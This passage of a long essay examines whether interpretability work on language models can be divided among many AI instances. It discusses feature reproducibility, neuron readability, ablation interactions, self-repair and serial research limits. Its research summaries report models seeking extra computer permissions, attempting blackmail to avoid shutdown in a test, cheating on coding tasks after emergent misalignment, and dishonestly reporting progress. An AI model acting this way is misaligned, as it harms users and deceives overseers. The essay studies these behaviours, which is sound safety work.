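|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

A team that labelled the largest dictionary would have about 978,000 labels for features that a second training run did not reproduce. The features that did recur made up only 13.7% of all activations in that dictionary, so the others are not just features that rarely activate.

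Of the features that did recur, 78% in the smallest dictionary and 48% in the largest were near copies of single neurons. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each one's positive and negative activations are counted separately, which is close to the 22,000 recurring features in the largest dictionary. So making the dictionary 30 times larger added few stable units beyond the number the network already had.

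The features that resembled neurons also accounted for most of the transcoder's ability to imitate the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP block's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. In one kind of transcoder, many of these other features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

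The features a team gets can depend on where training starts. When the researchers started the features at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share whose input direction resembled a neuron's after training rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder learned faster. These results come from transcoders, mostly from one layer of one model, so they don't prove that SAE features are equally arbitrary. But Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose that found the same disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds.

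### The cat, the car and the letter V

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He worked on the early studies of image models at OpenAI and started the project that labelled every neuron in GPT-2 and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In his essay, he revisits the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons and argues that they were errors.

One of them is neuron 4e:55 of the image model InceptionV1, the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, explains that Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron and at its connections to earlier and later neurons. He concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames or jets of water have the same shape and also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes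 suppress it. A researcher sorting the images by object would have found two unrelated categories, although the neuron was responding to one shape.

The other example is the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. This matters because storing a concept in overlapping neurons is useful only if the network can recover it. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

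He proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. A neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that it will start to combine unrelated things, while recursive generalization predicts that its neurons will become broader but stay coherent. DeepTech reports that Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. The layer then had neurons for broader shapes, such as continuous curves and closed rings, instead of neurons for curves at particular angles. This supports his theory of recursive generalization, at least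 for simple shapes, though a layer that detects curves may be an easy case because its concepts are already closely related.

He blames much of the remaining mess on old network designs and poor tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a modern network of similar size trained on the same data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also suggests that design matters. It describes a language model designed so that only a few neurons can be active at a time. When a language model labeled 100 of these neurons, it could use the labels to classify new passages with an accuracy of 0.866. That is 43% higher than for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The ordinary model's accuracy was therefore about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

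### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata estimates how many jobs neurons have in a language model that was not redesigned to be readable, based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The estimate treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

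He warns that these numbers are imprecise, because they depend on what counts as one job and which activations are too weak to matter. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Some of its jobs seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. The 90% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.7%, because the models, tools and standards were all different.

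A bigger worry is that the theory may be too easy to satisfy. A capable language model can probably find some link between almost any two topics, and if every link counts as an offshoot, every neuron has one job. Researchers can guard against this by using the explanation to predict what else will activate the neuron. DeepTech describes such a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used each explanation to write new text that should activate the neuron, along with text of similar meaning that should not. For the explanations that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that were not. So the explanations mostly did more than fit the known examples, but about a quarter of their positive predictions failed.

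### Three tests on a larger model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) provides fuller evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, so the paper is not an independent check on his essay.

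The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. On every token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the loss started at 2.0, this rise would lower the typical probability the model gives the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This helps the case for neurons because neurons are hardest to interpret when they activate weakly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's activating passages from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on passages with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on passages from the full range of activations. If the weak activations contribute little, an instance can mostly ignore them. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears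 in one conversation in a million could depend on weak activations without affecting the average.

In the second test, Tigges and colleagues examined what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used the result, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a second, rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but found that neurons with several modes had only a small number of them.

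The third test was whether a description written by an agent could stand in for the neuron. It had three parts:

- **Prediction.** A judge that had read the description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text. Random text makes this easy, because it rarely resembles what the description covers.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. If switching off a neuron did 120 units of damage and at most 100 were repairable, the guesses would repair 73. The figure covers only strong activations.
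- **Writing new text.** Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. A description could do well at prediction by naming the topic, even if it got the activation strength wrong on every token.

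These results would not favour neurons if any direction in the activations gave similar ones. Text clusters by topic, so a random direction might also fire mostly on a few kinds of text and be fairly easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues therefore included baselines that analyse random directions as if they were neurons. If a random direction has as few modes as a real neuron, the small number comes from the text or the method, but if it has many more, the small number is particular to neurons. Results from transcoders support the second possibility. The features began in random directions, and those that two training runs had in common had usually turned towards a neuron.

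### Replies and objections

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 286,000, up from about 14,000 in the smallest. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one family.

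inneratom-ai also found that the Qwen model Goodfire tested looks less sparse if all of its neurons count. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, which processes every token. Counting this expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons and not 7.8%. If the neurons are all ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the limit. That is still a small share, so the objection is less to the sparsity of neurons than to the idea that larger models are simpler to explain.

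Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. testingthewaters asks what text Goodfire used, and proposes tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These tests are especially useful to auditors, who need to know what a neuron does on a jailbreak, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text.

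The best-known critics responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before the technical paper appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports three objections. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives outsiders unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

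The November paper answers part of Potts's objection by replacing the hunch with measurements, but it doesn't answer his and Hilton's main question, which is how much readable neurons would help. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true. Someone could know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still be unable to say how the model writes a proof or comes to deceive a user. Cammarata concedes some of this in the same summary, where he says that some people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

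### Does a readable neuron make an independent task?

Dividing the work also requires the tasks to be independent. Neurons could be readable without being independent, or the reverse.

Readable neurons help with labelling, which was already easy to divide, and a second team would start from the same list of neurons. Some other uses of neurons also divide into independent tasks. For example, an AI instance can test how well one neuron detects harmful text without knowing what the others do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

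But researchers could interpret several of the neurons in this dispute only after they looked at the neurons around them. The V-shape explanation drew on the connections of neuron 4e:55, and Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's modes by the neurons around it. An instance can trace those connections by itself, but they mean little until somebody knows what the neighbouring neurons do. According to DeepTech, Cammarata expects the work to become easier, because each neuron that researchers explain helps them explain the neurons connected to it. That would help anyone who wants a complete account, but researchers would have to explain the easier neurons before the harder ones.

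Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the clearest example of neurons that are readable but not independent in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B looks polysemantic from its input because it responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output.

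Yet Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The neurons involved are readable, since they mostly represent concepts related to the fact, but no single one encodes the fact itself. An instance that switched off only its assigned neuron would often see the model still answer correctly, and might conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with the answer.

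The same can happen with a single concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron for "red" in the layer they studied. Three polysemantic neurons were active instead, while the transcoder had clean features for "red" that combined two to four neurons. Three instances could each describe one of the three neurons accurately without any reporting that the model was representing a colour. So being able to label readable neurons separately doesn't make it possible to explain the model's answers separately.

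## What do separate tasks miss when a mechanism spans many parts?

The main objection to dividing interpretability into separate tasks is that many important mechanisms are spread over several parts, as Gemma's three neurons for "red" illustrate. The objection covers three cases that need different remedies.

The effect of a compositional mechanism depends on a combination of parts. In the attribution graph example, the month feature added 2 to the input of the "April" feature, and the "next in a sequence" feature added 1.5. If "April" becomes active only when its input is above 3, neither feature can activate it alone.

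In a cross-layer mechanism, each layer carries out one step of a computation, so no layer contains all of it.

An emergent mechanism is a property of the whole network, or of a large part of it, and no single part is responsible. Suppose 1,000 features each make a model's replies 0.1% more flattering. An instance that switches off one feature will see almost no change and will correctly report that the feature hardly matters. If every instance rounds its small effect to zero, the team will miss the total effect, even though the individual effects just add up and there may be no interaction to discover.

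### Two parts and three ablations

Suppose a network's output is 1 if either part A or part B is on, and 0 if both are off. Switching off A alone changes nothing because B still produces the output, and vice versa. Two AI instances that each tested one part would both report no effect, and neither would find that switching off both parts eliminates the output.

If the mechanism needs both parts, switching off either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each instance would report that its part is responsible for the entire output. The separate effects would add up to 2, although the full output is only 1.

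The interaction measures how far the separate effects are from the joint one:

interaction = effect of removing both − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

| How the parts combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| They add up | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

A team can add up the separate results for two parts only if the interaction between them is zero, and it has to remove both parts together to check that.

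Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and found all three in GPT-2 small. They also showed that a team can often tell the gates apart while still testing one connection at a time. Most circuit searches use "noising", which starts from a normal prompt and damages one connection. "Denoising" starts from a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour and restores one connection. In an OR gate, either part is enough, so restoring A alone brings the output back to 1, and denoising finds the parts that noising misses. In an AND gate, both parts are needed, so restoring one does nothing and only noising finds them. Both methods find the connections in an ADDER gate, where the effects add up.

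This helps with dividing the work, because a million connections would need two million tests, far fewer than testing every pair. Two OR connections that lead into the same part are also likely to be each other's backups, so the tests suggest which connections belong together.

Chen and colleagues checked their classification on the indirect-object task by removing either one or two connections of the same type. Removing one connection did little at OR gates, but at AND gates it did about as much damage as removing two. OR gates almost always joined parts with the same function, while AND gates usually joined parts with different functions. ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two types, which suggests that separate measurements capture much of what this circuit does. But the proportions depended on the search method, since one method found similar numbers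 of all three types and another found far more ADDER connections.

Both tests miss some mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism has three parts and outputs 1 whenever at least two of them work, and 0 otherwise. Removing one part leaves two, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one part when all three are off leaves the output at 0. Neither test changes the output, although removing all three parts would reduce it from 1 to 0.

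### Self-repair

Real networks often compensate for an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit were an early example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that switching off one attention layer can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have explained the backups.

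In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect (how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token) with how far that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. An AI instance that relied on the ablation would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

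Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head. An instance therefore can't correct its result by a fixed percentage.

Some self-repair doesn't come from a backup at all. Before a model produces its output, it divides the running total that all the layers have added to by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything that remains counts for more. If *r* is the old size divided by the new size, then

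change in score ≈ (*r* − 1) × original score − *r* × direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and *r* is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the model recovers 0.19 of the lost 0.5 even though no other part behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. The effect links every part to every other, but an instance can calculate it from its own ablation without knowing anything about the other parts.

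The rest of self-repair is harder to handle if later parts react to damage in unpredictable ways. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one, and that the "repair" is a fixed link already at work before the ablation. They had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then changed the core's signal in steps and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions. Most contributions followed a straight line:

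contribution = *own* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when the core behaves normally, 0 when its signal is neutral and −1 when it carries the opposite signal. Suppose a later neuron has *own* = 0.5 and *γ* = −1. Normally it contributes −0.5, which works against the right verdict. When the core's signal is neutral, it contributes 0.5, which supports the verdict. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has just switched on.

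Of the 81 later directions, 52 opposed the core in this way, 16 reinforced it and 13 showed no reliable link. The lines also predicted held-out results at intermediate strengths. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights of the same kind.

The evidence comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 isn't a general rate. But if the finding holds more widely, an instance can look for a backup in the intact model instead of waiting for one to appear.

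The same experiments also support the objection. In models with two core neurons, a small disturbance to both changed the later parts by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each one alone. Two instances that each studied one core neuron would have underestimated the pair's combined effect.

### Features that work in combination

A feature can encourage or discourage the same behaviour, depending on which other features it combines with. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to give itself more permissions on a computer. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive. The features had also been part of thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." The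 label "security risk" was correct, but the researchers couldn't tell from it what suppressing the feature would do.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for combinations throughout several models by measuring synergy, the information that two parts carry only together. Suppose two heads each switch at random between strong and weak, and the model takes one of two next steps depending on whether they match. Knowing one head's state leaves the odds at 50:50, so each head alone carries 0 bits of information about the next step. Knowing both states determines the next step, so the pair carries 1 bit.

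The researchers recorded how active each head was while a model wrote 100-token replies, then calculated the synergy of every pair. The middle layers had the most synergistic pairs. In a model whose training they could follow, this pattern appeared only as the model learned. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads hurt performance on maths problems more than adding it to the most redundant heads or to randomly chosen ones.

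These results suggest that interactions are important to what models can do and are concentrated in certain places. The results don't explain any particular mechanism, because the measurements record the strength of a head's output and not its content. Middle layers may also be especially important for maths for other reasons, which a comparison with random heads from the whole model can't rule out.

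### Computations spread over depth

The Jacobian lens, a new tool from Anthropic described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, makes some cross-layer computations visible. For each layer and each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts so that the direction reflects a general tendency rather than one context. They can then see which words a layer's activations promote most.

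When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 about 70% of the way through the network, 42 a little later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Changing the activations at these depths confirmed that the model used those activations for the corresponding steps.

If each instance studied one layer, one might find the number 21 and another 42, and neither would have evidence that the second number came from doubling the first. An instance that reads all the layers on a single prompt can see the sequence. Teams can therefore avoid part of this problem by dividing the work by prompt instead of by layer, as attribution graphs already do.

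A concept that persists through many layers creates a similar problem, because labelling it may become many separate tasks if each layer has its own dictionary. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers together. The concept can then appear once, and one instance can study it wherever it occurs.

### A workspace that many parts share

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that specialised processes in the brain post some of their results to a shared workspace, where many other processes can use them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the lens to present evidence that language models have developed something similar. In the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but later parts of the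 network amplify them much more strongly than other directions.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time.

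Another experiment tested whether different computations use the same representation. A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the expected answer in 76 cases, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, so the lens may have missed the representation the model was using.

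This work weakens the objection for multi-step reasoning. An instance can often read an intermediate result such as "spider" from a small set of directions, even if hundreds of parts helped compute it. The instance also has fewer combinations to consider, because 25 active directions make only 300 pairs.

A shared workspace makes it harder to explain the parts around it separately. An instance that studies only the parts that write "France" to the workspace can't predict what the model will do with it, because that depends on which other parts read it. The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model combined them. Barez raised the same problem about flat lists of concepts.

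A blackmail test shows how much the combination of concepts can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Its workspace contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. An instance that studied only "leverage" couldn't have predicted either result.

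Much of a model's processing also bypasses the workspace. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace after a Spanish passage, the model's answer for a famous author in the passage's language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also run without appearing in the workspace. Reading the workspace is a good first step for a team, but it can't replace studying individual parts.

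### Changes in the whole model

In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in ways it was not trained to. The workspace research examined such a model, created by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The model first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then practised on real training tasks, where it often cheated. It also became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as a coding agent.

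Instances that each studied one kind of misbehaviour could miss the common cause, as with the hidden goal behind the 47 biases. The lens did find a common sign. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked highly when the misaligned model began its reply, but were almost absent in a normal model. One user had only asked for a program to check credit card numbers, which gave the model no test to cheat on. The words appeared even in a version that had learned from the documents but hadn't yet practised cheating.

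This experiment measured how often the words appeared, not whether they caused the misbehaviour. It also found no such sign on requests unrelated to coding. A team may be able to use the lens to detect that something is wrong with a model without learning how the misbehaviour works.

The same research provides causal evidence about a different broad change. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted it during a task. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

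A group of 176 directions accounted for most of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. The researchers found the group by comparing the model before and after training. On a second benchmark, removing a similar group of 63 directions reversed only part of the improvement. Researchers can therefore sometimes locate causes of an emergent change, but in this case they had to start from the whole model and work down to the parts.

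Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a formal definition. They call behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome. Even two interacting parts can meet this definition, so it includes many mechanisms that are compositional in the sense used here. One of the tests they describe begins with a measure of the whole system, *V*, such as how deceptive a model's replies are at a given moment:

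*Ψ* = information that *V* carries about its own later value − sum of the information that each part carries about that later value

Suppose *V* carries 1 bit and each of ten parts carries 0.05 bits. Then *Ψ* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is evidence of emergence because the whole contains information that the parts don't contain separately. If each part carries 0.3 bits instead, *Ψ* is 1 − 3 = −2. A negative *Ψ* is inconclusive, because it could result from the parts repeating the same information even if there is also synergy among them.

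Instances could measure the parts separately, and someone would then only have to add up the results and compare the sum with the whole. But a person or an instance has to choose *V* first, and they can't do that for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

### The number of combinations

The obvious way to find interactions is to test every combination. For one million features, the number of pairs is

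1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

The tests of feature pairs are independent, so instances could run them in any order. But if each test took one second, 1,000 instances would need almost 16 years. At a hundredth of a cent per test, they would cost $50 million. A large AI company could afford that, but $50 million would cover only one prompt per pair. Two features may interact on one prompt and not on another, so a proper search would cost many times more.

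Testing pairs of features may not be enough either. Suppose a behaviour occurs when an odd number of three features are active, and each is active half the time. Knowing the state of any two leaves the odds at 50:50, so measuring synergy for every pair would find none. Ablating one feature would change the output on some prompts, but the increases and decreases would cancel out on average. A million features make about 167 quadrillion groups of three, and testing them all would take the same 1,000 instances more than five million years.

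Riedl and Rosas note that a complete account of how parts share information becomes impractical with six or more parts. They describe several ways to reduce the work. One is to measure only the interactions of interest, which requires some idea of where to look. Another is to analyse small groups of parts separately, such as every group of three, and combine the results. A million features would form far too many groups of three to analyse.

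### Which combinations are worth testing?

Most pairs of parts may never interact. *The Hydra Effect* found that layers are fairly loosely coupled, with an ablation in one layer affecting only a few later ones. Features are also rarely active. If two unrelated features are each active in 0.01% of passages, both will be active in only about one passage in 100 million.

This is a good reason not to test all 500 billion pairs, but it doesn't prove that the untested pairs are harmless. Even a few affected layers can contain many features, and a dangerous behaviour might depend on a combination that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

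Teams can choose which pairs to test by looking for features that are active together. If 100 features are active at one point in a prompt, they form 4,950 pairs, which a thousand instances could test in seconds at the same rate. This method would catch the kind of backup that Ahmad and colleagues describe, because its parts are already active and working against the core, but it would miss a backup that is inactive until something else fails.

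Connection strength can also help a team choose which pairs of parts to test, and a program can calculate it without running any prompts. Ahmad and colleagues compared what each core neuron writes with what each later direction reads. They ranked the 81 directions by how closely the two matched, and this ranking correlated at 0.73 with the ranking by measured strength. If a team kept an average of 100 strongly connected partners for each of a million features, it would have 50 million pairs to test. Again at one second per pair, a thousand instances could test them in about 14 hours.

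That number depends on the assumption that strong connections are the ones that matter. Comparing weights predicts how strong a connection is but not whether one feature promotes or suppresses the other. It also covers only direct connections, so it can miss features that affect each other only through a third.

A team that already knows one important part can search for its partners by switching that part off and then ablating each of the others in turn, which takes about a million tests instead of 500 billion. Ahmad and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gong and colleagues that finds backups this way. The method needs a known part to start from, so it won't find a mechanism in which every part looks unimportant at the start.

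### Interactions as tasks

Once a team has a list of candidate interactions, it can give each one to an instance as a separate task. Each task would then cover a pair or small group of features instead of a single feature. For a pair, the instance would measure the output with both features on, with each one off, and with both off, then calculate the interaction and look for an explanation. The measurements don't depend on results for other pairs, but the explanation does depend on earlier work because the instance has to know what the two features represent.

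The instances would also have to disturb the parts by comparable amounts. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero can barely change its signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average has a similar problem. Two instances that used different ablations could report different interactions for the same pair of parts, even if neither made a mistake. Fixing the size of the disturbance could avoid this, but the team would need matched prompts to know what a neutral or opposite signal would be.

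Before the interaction tasks can begin, the team has to choose a behaviour to measure and find prompts that produce it. The list of parts must include the ones the mechanism uses, in units that don't split or hide them. The team also has to decide how many parts to test together, since a search through pairs can miss a mechanism that needs three. Researchers had most of this information for the indirect-object circuit because they had designed the task. For a hidden behaviour, the interaction tasks might have to wait until an audit succeeds in supplying it.

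## How much faster do thousands of instances make the work?

While the interaction tasks wait for an audit to finish, a thousand instances can't speed them up. Waits of this kind limit how much time extra instances can save. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Here *S* is how many times faster the work becomes, *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and *N* is the number of instances. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is serial, meaning its steps must happen one after another.

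Suppose a project would take one instance 100 days, and 90 of those days consist of independent tasks. A thousand instances can finish these tasks in about two hours. The other 10 days of work still take 10 days, so the whole project gets only about 10 times faster. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

| Share that can run in parallel | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | 10,000 instances | Upper limit |
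|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91.0 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

When 95% of the work can run in parallel, going from 1,000 instances to 10,000 makes it almost no faster. Reducing the serial share from 5% to 1% would let the original 1,000 instances finish the work more than four times as fast.

Labelling features is close to the bottom row, and it costs little enough that money is rarely the obstacle. But *p* has to describe the whole project. To explain a behaviour, a team also has to train the dictionary, find the circuit, interpret the parts it shares with other circuits and test how they interact. Several of these steps need the results of earlier ones.

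The share also depends on the size of the target model. Suppose the 10 serial days stay the same, but a larger model requires 9,000 days of independent tasks. One instance would need 9,010 days, and a thousand would need 19, making them 474 times faster. So thousands of instances are most valuable on the largest models, but even there the project can't take less than 10 days.

These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that dividing the work costs nothing and that no two instances do the same thing.

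### Research that has to happen in order

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, applied the same distinction to AI alignment research. He thought the clearest case of parallel work was a "sufficiently large army of people" studying an artificial mind, and the clearest case of serial work was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. As a rule of thumb, he expected work to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave.

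Soares thought interpretability work could be done in parallel only if developers first built minds that people can make sense of and researchers had good enough tools for looking inside them. He doubted that this would happen in practice. Thousands of AI instances could supply the labor, but they would still need the tools.

He illustrated the distinction with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people to a chunk doesn't shorten it. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the rest (36 × 25 = 900), and adding more people would not make the work finish any sooner.

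Soares used the model to argue against speeding up AI development for the sake of alignment research. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the long chunks. Work that brings dangerous AI two years closer leaves too little time for them, even if it also completes all 900 parallel years.

He invented the numbers, but he had a reason for expecting long serial chunks. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts. Those concepts last until a new generation learns enough of the technical work, without too many of the old habits, to replace them.

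If Cammarata is right to reject superposition, interpretability researchers spent years building tools around a mistake, and running more instances to label SAE features would not have corrected it. But parallel work also contributed to the change of mind, since part of the evidence comes from agents that examined many neurons.

One commenter on Soares's essay argued that some interpretability work is serial too, such as working out the best way to interpret transformers. The commenter's example was SoLU, a change to the design of language models that Anthropic had recently tried in order to make neurons easier to interpret. Another commenter pointed out that people may need the results of parallel research to know which serial problems to work on, which makes the two kinds of research hard to separate.

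A third commenter objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as the pace of wartime technology suggests. The reply was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, but a great many engineers could work in parallel once somebody had invented the framework. Labelling followed roughly this course, becoming easy to divide after researchers had worked out what a feature is, how to extract one and how to score a label.

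### When extra instances add nothing

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, gives a more general account of why research is hard to divide. Trammell argues that ideas differ from goods because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, while a second robot factory produces more robots. Doubling the number of researchers therefore helps only if they do different things and can combine the results.

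He calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". It includes the means to divide work, carry it out, coordinate it and put the results together. In his model, progress depends on

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort that people know how to use at once)

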